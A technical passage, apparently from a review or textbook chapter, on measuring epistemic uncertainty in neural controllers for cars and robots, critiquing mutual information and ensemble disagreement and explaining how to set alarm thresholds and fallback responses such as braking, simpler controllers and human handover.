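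Mutual information is easy to compute with steering bins, and variance only requires assigning each bin $k$ an angle $\theta_k$. The noise variance of sample $t$ is $\sum_k p_{tk}(\theta_k-\mu_t)^2$. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* cautions that numbering ordered classes assumes meaningful distances between them, but steering bins have real distances in degrees. Using both measures makes sense here because variance shows how far apart the samples' steering angles are, while mutual information also detects differences between distributions with the same mean.

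Mixture density networks need mutual information for the same reason, and the bound from Guilhoto's group is a practical substitute. For a robot arm with a small ensemble, the trace of the between-sample covariance is the safest choice, provided the engineer first divides each joint's output by its tolerance.

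## Why a low reading does not prove that the network knows

Mutual information and between-sample variance both measure how much the weight samples disagree. The reading is low when the samples have all learned the correct action, but it is also low when they share a mistake, when training has made them alike, or when their outputs are mildly scattered rather than sharply opposed. All of this can happen on an ordinary road with a working camera and untampered input.

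### Conflict and ignorance

A coin from the box of two-headed and two-tailed coins has a mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Suppose a second box holds coins of every bias in equal numbers, from always tails to always heads. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) points out that a uniform belief like this, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits. Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both boxes, because heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss. For the second box, the remaining 0.72 bits are expected entropy, which engineers normally interpret as noise in the data.

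The same applies to a controller that chooses between left and right. If its weight samples' probabilities for left are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an alarm with a threshold of half a bit does not go off.

Wimmer's group judges the measures against a list of properties. A belief here means a distribution over the possible probabilities of an action, such as the one the weight samples form.

- Uncertainty is never negative.
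- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief puts all its weight on a single probability.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief.
- Spreading a belief out around the same mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
- Moving a belief closer to fifty-fifty without changing its shape does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty.
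- Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

As the coins show, mutual information lacks the third property. It also lacks the last. A uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 has 0.04 bits of mutual information, and an equally wide belief between 0.45 and 0.85 has more. Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 bits for the second belief, but integrating the entropy gives 0.043, and no uniform belief of this width can exceed 0.068. Location therefore does affect mutual information, but much less than Wimmer and colleagues report.

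They also seem to be mistaken in listing the fourth property as violated, because their example shifts the mean from 0.7 to 0.5 and so doesn't test the property. In a later paper with several of the same authors, Sale and colleagues prove that a closely related entropy measure satisfies the strict version of the property. With two actions, that measure is twice the mutual information.

The coin result follows from the formula for mutual information, which averages how far each sample's prediction diverges from the mean prediction. Samples split between two opposite predictions are as far from the mean as possible, while a uniform belief includes many samples close to it. Wimmer's group conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

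Mutual information is the average amount that one observation reveals. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and a second holds coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single toss reveals everything about a coin from the first box, which is 1 bit, but little about a coin from the second. Ten tosses reveal an average of 1.23 bits about the second coin's bias and still only 1 bit about the first. Mutual information is therefore correct for its original use, choosing the next label to request, but it can understate how much remains to be learned.

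Some of the required properties are also open to question. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians and decision theorists dispute whether the uniform belief should score highest. Alamri and colleagues prove that only variance-type measures are unaffected by location, meaning where the predicted probabilities are centred. This property may not be desirable for a controller, because disagreement over whether a dangerous swerve has a probability of 1% or 5% matters more than disagreement over whether it is 48% or 52%.

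An alarm mainly needs to rank inputs correctly, and mutual information does this about as well as the variance measure that Sale's group proposed. They trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. Mutual information was higher for a digit than for a piece of clothing 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for variance. For networks trained on pictures of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%.

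The criticism matters more when an engineer uses the readings to diagnose why the network is uncertain. Wimmer's group trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of four cases, expected entropy started high and fell as the data grew. The noise in the images had not changed, so part of what looked like noise was lack of knowledge. In another test, they shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels, and accuracy fell sharply. Expected entropy rose, but in most cases mutual information stayed very low.

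### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with the right data, but more of the same data may not reduce it. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction that is easy to illustrate with a robot.

Suppose a delivery robot learns to drive in warehouse A, where people turn left or right at the junction at random. In warehouse B everyone follows a fixed rule, either always left or always right. Call the rule $J$, and suppose that both versions are equally likely at the start. What people do in warehouse A does not depend on $J$, so even a million recordings $\mathcal{D}_n$ from there leave the odds at fifty-fifty. The robot now reaches the junction in warehouse B, where the correct turn $Y$ is simply whatever $J$ prescribes:

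$$I(J; Y \mid \mathcal{D}_n) = H(Y \mid \mathcal{D}_n) - H(Y \mid J, \mathcal{D}_n) = \log 2 - 0$$

Mutual information stays at $\log 2$ (0.69 nats) no matter how much training data comes from warehouse A, but a single recording from warehouse B reduces it to zero.

Kendall and Gal use a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove. If "data" means more data from the usual source, the robot's uncertainty is not epistemic under this definition. When measured by mutual information, all of it is epistemic. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure. Young accepts that the definition still works if "enough data" includes data from other places, but then whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where a team can collect data. Alamri and colleagues extend the point to other resources, since a larger network or longer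 training can also remove uncertainty that more data would not.

How much a recording reduces uncertainty can depend heavily on its source. Suppose people in warehouse B break the rule 10% of the time, which lowers the starting uncertainty to 0.368 nats. By Young's bounds, ten recordings from B cut that to less than 0.01 nats. If the team instead keeps collecting its usual mixture, in which one recording in 10,000 comes from B, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 7,800 recordings.

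More data from the training region can even increase uncertainty outside it. In one of Young's simulations, the training region gave no information about how strongly the output varied elsewhere. Mutual information outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 examples. The increase is small, but it shows why a fall in the reading after more training drives is a poor test of an alarm.

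In the warehouse example, exact mutual information gives the right warning. The trouble starts when a real ensemble has to estimate it.

### Agreement and disagreement that come from training

Young proves two results about ensembles, and each applies to a different kind of training.

In the first case, the networks train on thousands of simulated warehouse pairs, and the simulator picks the rule for B afresh for each pair. The best forecast for a new warehouse B is fifty-fifty, and every network that trains for long enough learns to give it. Because the networks then agree exactly, their estimated mutual information is zero, and the full 0.69 nats appears as expected entropy, as if the correct turn were random.

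The proof needs three assumptions. The networks must be able to represent the forecast with the lowest average loss, and that forecast must be unique. Training must come close to that forecast from almost any random start. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, change smoothly with the predictions and equal zero when they are identical. Mutual information and between-sample variance both meet these conditions.

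Young checked the result with ensembles of eight small networks in the version with 10% rule-breaking. The true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout, but the estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

These assumptions fit models trained across many tasks, including models that adapt to a new task from examples in their input, but not a steering ensemble that learns once from a fixed set of drives. Even for the models that fit, predictive entropy stays at its correct value of 0.69 nats, so an alarm on total uncertainty would still sound. The problem affects only alarms that use disagreement alone.

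The second result covers a linear model with more weights than training examples. The examples contain no noise, and gradient descent in very small steps reduces the squared error to zero. Each network starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training moves the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs, so in every other direction they keep their random starting values. Let $x_\perp$ be the part of a new input $x$ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The variance across the ensemble is then

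$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha^2\,|x_\perp|^2 , \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{posterior}} = \tau^2\,|x_\perp|^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior over the true weights. The engineer chooses $\alpha$ to make training run well, and it has no connection to $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is half of $\tau$, the ensemble reports a quarter of the true variance. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 networks, the measured variance typically differed from the formula by 1.9%.

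In the linear case, ensemble disagreement can still be used to trigger an alarm, so Young goes too far in concluding that it reflects the training procedure and not the uncertainty. The error is the same factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the true posterior does, and a threshold chosen on test drives accounts for the factor. The absolute value means little, however, and two ensembles with different starting scales can give very different readings on the same frame. In deep networks, the factor is also not guaranteed to be the same for every input.

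### Two readings that rise and fall together

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the two estimates can vary separately. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet photographs with twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between expected entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate) was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

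Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones. A network has seen fewer of them and should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi's group treated disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, so the photographs' ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap between the models' aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

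They then tested how well each method could distinguish clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones, on which accuracy fell by 27%. Other measures computed from the same samples often did better than the disagreement measures. The best sampling method was an ensemble of several output layers on shared features, but it did no better than an ordinary single network when it scored inputs by mutual information instead of its best measure.

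Later tests had similar results. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles and dropout networks with three classes of images left out, then measured how well each reading detected the missing classes. Expected entropy often did better than mutual information, although in theory only mutual information should respond to unfamiliar classes. They also cite a 2024 study by Kahl and colleagues on labelling every pixel of an image, in which methods that separated the two kinds of uncertainty on simulated data did not consistently do so on real data. The benchmark that Guilhoto's group cite for continuous outputs found equally strong correlations.

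Two highly correlated readings can both still give a warning, but they are less useful for telling whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Trained networks seldom separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity as cleanly as in the worked example of the fork and the unfamiliar road. A controller that dismisses high expected entropy as "only noise" may be discarding its best evidence that the road is unfamiliar.

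### Larger networks disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that weight samples from larger networks disagreed less, although one might expect them to disagree more because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks and dropout networks with 30 passes, varying the width of two hidden layers and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where they had expected a peak.

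The same happened with an ensemble of ten ResNet18 image networks. As the training set shrank, mutual information rose, as it should, down to about a thousand images. Below that, it fell, and it no longer separated the images that the ensemble classified correctly from those it got wrong.

Fellaji and Pennerath then used mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. This worked well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, it did worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar house numbers had lower readings than the familiar photographs. The same happened for small networks with plenty of data, which they could not explain. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the larger networks were usually more accurate for a given amount of data.

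Christensen and colleagues tested four sizes of the image classifier EfficientNet, with 4.02, 7.72, 17.57 and 40.76 million weights. Expected entropy and mutual information both fell as the networks grew, but mutual information fell faster, dropping to about 20% of predictive entropy in the largest networks. The larger networks were nevertheless better at detecting the missing classes. The finite-sample bounds explain part of the fall in mutual information's share.

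The two studies are compatible. Larger networks give smaller readings that can still rank inputs well when data is plentiful, but the ranking can fail when data is scarce. Neither study tested a controller, but fine-tuning a large robot policy on a few hundred demonstrations looks more like the dangerous, low-data case than training PilotNet on 72 hours of driving does.

It is also unclear how much of the shrinkage is an error. Adding weights does not necessarily make the outputs more uncertain. Young cites a 2026 result by David Rügamer showing that many weight settings can remain possible even when the data fully determine the function they compute. Larger networks are also usually more accurate, so some of their agreement is justified.

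Another explanation, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to Andreas Kirsch, is that a large network already acts as an ensemble. Suppose each large network effectively averages the steering angles of 16 smaller networks inside it, and those angles vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The standard deviation between large networks is then only 1 degree, and the between-sample variance falls from 16 to 1. Averaging reduces the variation caused by differences between the small networks, but not the errors they share.

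### Errors that every sample shares

All the weight samples in a typical Bayesian controller have the same architecture and learn from the same data and labels. Anything wrong with these affects every sample in the same way. If $y$ is the correct steering angle, the average squared error of the samples splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(\mu_t - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$$

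The average squared error of the sampled networks is the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance between their predictions. The alarm measures only the variance. Suppose five networks steer to 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 degrees when the correct angle is 0. Their average squared error is 64.02, of which the alarm detects 0.02. Decision confidence with a tolerance of 2 degrees is 100%, because the five angles agree to within 2 degrees.

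Alamri and colleagues derive a similar split for a wide class of loss functions. It has one term for disagreement, one for average entropy and a third, which they call grounding, for the distance between the averaged prediction and the true distribution. A controller cannot compute the grounding term on the road because the true distribution is unknown there.

Labels are the simplest source of shared error. If the steering sensor on the recording car read 2 degrees too far to the left, every network learns the same 2-degree error. More drives with the same sensor make the networks agree more closely without correcting it.

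The choice of training data can also lead networks to agree on a wrong answer. If every stop line in the training drives had a traffic light above it, all the networks may learn to brake for the light and ignore the line. At a stop line without a light, they would then all drive on. Retraining on random subsets of the drives would not reveal this, because each subset contains the same coincidence.

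A network's architecture limits what it can learn from any amount of data. In an experiment by Alamri and colleagues, the true boundary between two classes was curved, but one of the models could draw only straight boundaries. More data brought that model closer to the best straight boundary but no closer to the true one. Its predictions still overstated the true uncertainty, which gives some warning, but anyone using the standard split would mistake the excess for noise. A network with more hidden units eliminated the excess.

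In the same experiment, with only 200 training examples, confidence rose steadily with network width. But the network closest to reality had an intermediate width, and the most confident networks were further off.

Better sampling does not correct an error that all the samples share. Bayes' rule divides probability among the weight settings that the architecture allows, and it treats the labels as correct apart from random noise. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the settings that fit best, even if all of them are wrong. A perfect run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would reproduce the same mistake with the same low uncertainty. Evidence of a shared error must come from outside the set of samples, for example from a second sensor or the outcomes of test drives.

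### Other ways to measure disagreement

Most of the proposed replacements keep the weight samples and change the formula. Sale and colleagues add up the variance of each action's probability across the samples. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) compares every sample with every other sample instead of with the average. Its formula treats one sample as the truth, measures the extra loss from predicting with another, and averages this loss over all pairs. The engineer can choose the loss function to suit the task.

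Applying these measures to beliefs about the probability of turning left shows how little some of the problems change:

| Belief | Mutual information (bits) | Label-wise variance | Pairwise, log loss (bits) | Pairwise, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.28 | 0.167 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Half certain left, half certain right | 1.00 | 0.500 | Infinite | 0.50 |
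| Uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| Uniform between 0.45 and 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.089 | 0.04 |

(The columns use different scales, so only values within a column are comparable.)

Label-wise variance gives the same value for both narrow beliefs, which fixes the dependence on location. But complete ignorance still scores only a third of the value for total conflict, hardly better than the 28% it scores with mutual information. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier write in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) that label-wise variance avoids the violations found in mutual information. The theorem from Sale's group does not support this claim for the uniform belief, which maximises the total variance but not its epistemic part.

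Grünefeld and colleagues also show the difference between conflict and ignorance in practice. They approximated the variance for large language models by measuring how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the weights. Their combined estimate ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones 63% of the time on questions where several plausible answers conflict, but it was close to chance on questions that only require recalling a fact.

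The pairwise measure with logarithmic loss goes further in the wrong direction, because it becomes infinite when two samples assign probability 1 to different actions. With zero-one loss, which counts only whether the chosen action is the best one, ignorance scores half as much as total conflict. This version is useful for controllers because it shows no uncertainty about the decision when every sample gives "left" a probability above 50%, even if the exact probabilities differ. However, it does not account for how close the alternatives are, so a small shift in the probabilities can make the reading jump.

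Hofman and colleagues also propose replacing the distribution over predictions with a credal set, the set of predictions that remain possible. Epistemic uncertainty is then the largest divergence between any two members of the set. This divergence reaches its maximum if every probability from 0 to 1 is possible, so complete ignorance scores as high as total conflict. However, a single badly trained network can determine the reading. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how often that would happen.

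All these measures are computed from the same predictions. If the weight samples all predict nearly the same wrong action, the variance is close to zero, the pairwise differences are too, and the credal set shrinks to nearly a point. Changing the formula cannot restore disagreement that training or network size has removed.

### Distance from the training data

Distance-based methods address ignorance more directly by comparing a new input with the training data. The Mahalanobis method takes the features $\phi$ that a trained network computes for an input and measures how far they lie from the centres $m_c$ of the training classes, using the covariance $S$ of the training features as a yardstick:

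$$d^2 = \min_c\,(\phi - m_c)^\top S^{-1}(\phi - m_c)$$

A steering network has no classes, but an engineer could use one centre for all the training features or group the drives by type. In the warehouse example, such a score could show that warehouse B is new even if every network predicts fifty-fifty, as long as the features differ between the two buildings.

In the ImageNet benchmark, Mahalanobis distance was the best method for detecting corrupted photographs, but it had an advantage because it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned on corruptions of the same severity. Its lead disappeared at the next level of severity. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a related method that adds constraints that should preserve distances inside the network, came last. It gave a corrupted photograph a higher score than a clean one only 67.5% of the time.

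Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, which is the strongest result in its favor. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two together come much closer to measuring unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately than the entropy split does. However, the distance score could not be used to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on familiar photographs.

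A distance score also misses errors in the labels. The road on which every network steers 2 degrees too far to the left may look exactly like the training drives, in which case its distance is small. The score can also raise false alarms, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, as Keller's group found with mild image noise.

A distance score is still the most useful addition to a disagreement alarm, because it can respond when the samples agree on an input that none of them has learned to handle. The engineer should test it on kinds of unfamiliar input that were not used to tune it, since the benchmark lead disappeared when the severity changed by one step.

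## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

An uncertainty measure such as mutual information or variance can improve safety only after engineers decide which readings are too high and how the machine should respond to them. They have to set the threshold separately for each controller, because readings change with the number of weight samples, the output format and retraining.

### Recording the controller's own driving

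The engineer first lets the finished controller drive in normal conditions and records the chosen measure on every frame. Recordings of another driver are a poor substitute because they may show situations that this controller seldom reaches, as Michelmore and colleagues point out in their 2019 study. If a human keeps to the lane centre and the network tends to drift 40 cm to the right, the human's footage does not include the view the network has most of the time.

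Adding an alarm changes the driving again, because a car that slows down whenever the network's uncertainty rises will reach the next bend at a different speed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes the general point that recorded runs reflect both the environment and the controller that collected them. The recording is therefore worth repeating with the alarm and its response switched on, to check that the false alarm rate has not changed.

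### From recordings to a threshold

Grewal and colleagues turned such recordings into a threshold as follows:

1. Divide each normal run into windows of equal length, such as one second, and keep the highest reading in each.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution to these maxima.
3. Choose the share $\varepsilon$ of normal windows that may cause a false alarm.
4. Set the threshold $\theta$ at the reading that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$.

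They kept each window's maximum because averaging had given less promising results in earlier work. The car doesn't have to wait for a window to end, since the first frame above the threshold decides the result.

The Gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has a long right tail. Its density is

$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, x^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta x},$$

where the shape $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ take the values that make the recorded readings most probable. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution, the threshold is $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$.

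The method comes from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019). Its monitor, SelfOracle, compresses and reconstructs each camera image and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It does not use weight samples. The error is an average of many squared pixel differences, so it roughly follows a Gamma distribution if each difference is roughly normal. In one of the paper's examples, the fit gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, for an average error of 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 1% of readings then puts the threshold at 0.065.

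This justification does not apply to weight samples. The between-sample variance of $T$ normally distributed outputs follows a Gamma distribution only if the true spread is the same on every frame, and the window maxima follow a different distribution. For an ensemble, the Gamma fit is just a convenient curve, so the engineer should compare it with a histogram of the readings.

The fit worked reasonably well for SelfOracle. With one version of the monitor, a target of 5% false alarms produced 4.2% on normal drives, and a target of 1% produced 0.3%. But the thresholds were set in sunshine, and they did not keep false alarms to the target rates in rain, snow, fog and darkness. In those conditions, the monitor raised false alarms in 13.4% of the windows that did not lead to a failure with the 5% target, and in 5.8% with the 1% target.

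### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but an hour contains 3,600 one-second windows.

| Share of normal windows below the threshold | False alarms per hour | Average time between them | Threshold in the SelfOracle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 180 | 20 seconds | 0.056 |
| 99% | 36 | 100 seconds | 0.065 |
| 99.9% | 3.6 | 17 minutes | 0.076 |
| 99.99% | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 0.086 |
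| 99.999% | 0.036 | 28 hours | 0.096 |

(The last column assumes that the window readings follow the Gamma distribution with $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$.)

Moving from 99% to 99.999% cuts false alarms by a factor of 1,000 but raises the threshold by less than 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted tail, where there are hardly any data. A normal run would have to last 28 hours to contain, on average, one window above the 99.999% level. Grewal's team had one normal run for each of three test sets, so their strictest thresholds were extrapolations.

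The strictest threshold does not always work best. Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle was useless below a false-alarm rate of 1% because it raised almost no alarms, true or false. In Grewal's tests, dropout worked best at the 99% level and ensembles at 99.9%.

It is easy to confuse frames with windows. If an engineer fits the distribution to single frames and the camera delivers 20 frames per second, a 99% threshold allows 720 false readings an hour. These readings tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so they cause fewer than 720 separate interruptions.

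The false-alarm rate also has to be compared with how often the controller fails. If the controller fails once in 100 hours and the alarm catches every failure, a 99.9% threshold produces 360 false alarms for each true one, and a 99.999% threshold produces 3.6. At the 99.9% threshold, slowing down briefly 3.6 times an hour may be acceptable, but few drivers would keep responding promptly to an alarm that was wrong 360 times out of 361.

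### Limiting false alarms per task

When a robot repeats a short task, the engineer can instead set the threshold from its successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple way to do this with conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking past results instead of fitting a curve. The engineer records the highest reading in each of $M$ successful runs, sorts these maxima from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position $(M+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is now the acceptable share of false alarms. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded runs.

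Using a single threshold for the whole run is cautious, because a robot may always be more uncertain when it grasps an object than when it moves its arm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025) therefore use a threshold that varies during the task. A varying threshold suits a task like picking up a cup, which has a similar sequence of stages every time, but an open-ended drive has no such sequence.

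The limit applies per run, so if a successful task takes 30 seconds and the robot repeats it without a break, a 5% limit allows six false alarms an hour.

### Choosing the threshold from failures

If the engineer also has recordings of failures, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what each threshold would achieve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of failures detected against the share of normal windows that cause a false alarm. The best point depends on how common failures are and how much each mistake costs:

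$$\text{cost per window} = \pi\,(1-\text{detection rate})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,(\text{false-alarm rate})\,c_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose $\pi$, the share of windows that precede a failure, is one in 10,000. A low threshold detects 95% of failures with false alarms in 1% of windows, and a high one detects 80% with false alarms in 0.1%. The low threshold is better if a missed failure is more than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm.

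This approach relies on failures that somebody has already seen or staged, so a threshold that works for fog and snow may be wrong for a flooded road. The Gamma method avoids this in principle because it needs only normal runs, but someone still has to choose between the 99% and 99.9% levels. Grewal's group reported each method at the level that performed best on their test failures, so labelled failures influenced the choice. In a real project, the engineer should choose the level on one set of failures and test it on another.

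Engineers can also use recorded faults to limit missed alarms instead of false ones. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* calibrates its monitor to trigger with high probability when the perception system fails. A monitor that always triggers would meet that requirement but be useless, so engineers still have to measure false alarms.

### Learning the threshold by trial and error

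Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) search for the threshold automatically in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*. Their fallback is a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The paper describes learning the network and the threshold together, but its algorithm starts with a trained network and then searches for the threshold.

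The algorithm draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution and tests each one in simulation. The network controls the machine at first. After an unfamiliar disturbance, such as a new obstacle, the fallback takes over permanently once uncertainty exceeds the candidate threshold. Each candidate scores one point for every step the network stays in control after the disturbance, plus $T$ points if the task succeeds, where $T$ is the number of steps in the run. The algorithm then refits the normal distribution to the best candidates and repeats. Without the points for network control, the search would settle on a threshold of zero, because the fallback generally performs better.

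This reward favours a late handover. In a run of 200 steps, ten more steps of network control are worth 10 points and success is worth 200, so gaining those ten steps raises the expected reward unless it adds 5 percentage points or more to the risk of failure. That risk may be acceptable for a simulated pole on a cart, but a car with passengers needs a much larger reward for success.

The learned thresholds worked on the cart and pole when the simulated mass suddenly dropped from 1.0 to as little as 0.1. They also worked on a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car, which passed control back in time to avoid a new obstacle. On the car, however, uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". Lowering the threshold helps only until it reaches the level of normal readings.

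*HG-DAgger* takes a related approach and learns a threshold on the network's uncertainty while a human expert supervises its training. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) recomputes its threshold during training as a percentile of recent uncertainty readings, because uncertainty changes as the network improves. A car on the road should not do this, because a long unfamiliar road would fill the record with high readings and raise the threshold until the alarm stopped.

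### Three levels of warning

With a single threshold, the engineer must choose between a mild early response and a strong late one. Michelmore's team instead combined mutual information with decision confidence, the probability that a network sampled from the weight distribution would produce an action within a set tolerance of the chosen one.

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
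|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | None |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 to just under 0.7 | Any value | Slow down and alert the operator to a possible hazard |
| Below 0.6 | Any value | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

The thresholds trigger in a sensible order. Suppose each weight sample puts all its probability on one of two steering bins that lie further apart than the tolerance. If mutual information is measured in nats, it passes 0.45 when about one sample in six differs from the majority. The operator gets an alert when more than three in ten differ, and the car brakes when more than four in ten do.

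The team chose these values by first running the car without an alarm and observing how uncertainty rose as the car approached an obstacle. They then tested the scheme in the driving simulator CARLA with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, using a network trained with mean-field variational inference. In unfamiliar conditions, the probability of staying safe rose from 0.00 to 0.90. Both figures have an error margin of 0.05 because the number of simulated runs was limited. In the scene used for training, the probability stayed at 1.00, and the car never asked the operator to take over.

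The result in the known scene matters as much as the improvement, because an alarm that always braked would also have prevented the collisions. However, the experiment covers only one kind of scenario, and the thresholds came from watching the same controller approach such an obstacle. Braking is also an especially good response to a stationary vehicle ahead. The experiment does not show which of the three levels prevented the collisions, so a team copying the scheme should test each one separately.

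### Braking

The system can brake without identifying why the samples disagree, and braking reduces the damage if a collision happens anyway, but it requires enough warning. Grewal and colleagues cite three seconds as sufficient lead time in their simulator. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres in that time. Firm braking at 6 m/s² stops it in 15 metres, but gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 45. At 60 miles per hour, even firm braking takes 60 metres.

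A stop can also create a hazard. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight, and a car that halts in a junction or fast lane may be hit from the side or from behind. Uncertainty tends to peak in such places. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 highest uncertainty readings from a simulated driving test. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, and changing lanes or crossing a junction in 36. Only 7 of the 100 scenes contained a collision, and 9 more contained other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting off traffic. An automatic emergency stop at every peak would have left the car in some hazardous places, usually for no benefit.

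Braking can also fail to prevent a crash. In a test from *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), uncertainty surged as the simulated car entered dense traffic. The controller, run without explicit distance constraints, tried to brake but could not keep a safe gap, and the car crashed.

Stopping works better where the car would have to give way anyway. Abouelazm's group tested it at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their car slowed to a stop whenever its estimate of how badly an action might turn out was more uncertain than in 90% of validation cases. In moderately heavy traffic, the success rate rose from 0.735 to 0.76, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.048 across training and test runs. A threshold this low would also trigger far too often if the response were to hand control to a human.

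The car also needs a way to start again. If it stops in front of something unfamiliar, the camera image and the uncertainty stay much the same. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a safety layer for driving networks, nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals in one simulated test. But in some cases the car avoided a collision and then stood still because the system found no permitted manoeuvre around the obstacle. A person on board or a remote operator would then have to take over.

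### A simpler controller

A simpler controller can control the machine while the network is unreliable. It might steer a car along its lane at low speed and then pull over, or hold a drone in position and then land it. Engineers can check this controller far more thoroughly than a large network because it has few rules and a narrow task.

The fallback controller must not depend on the input that made the network uncertain. In Lee's simulations, the fallback received the car's exact state, while the driving network received only a camera image. If a real fallback estimated the car's position from the same camera, fog on the lens could make both fail at once. Radar, wheel sensors or a stored map would make the two more independent.

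The handover also has to come while a safe course is still available. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* guarantees safety only if perception is reliable at every step before the fallback starts. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its theory assumes a workable fallback action exists. On an icy bend taken too fast, there may be no such action. In testing, the engineer should therefore start the fallback from the states in which the alarm went off, not only from a calm stretch of road.

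### Asking a human

Human drivers can deal with situations that no engineer anticipated, but someone who has not been steering needs time to work out what is happening. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 13 metres during each second of delay. It therefore makes sense to brake and call the driver at the same time, as Michelmore's scheme does when confidence falls below 0.6.

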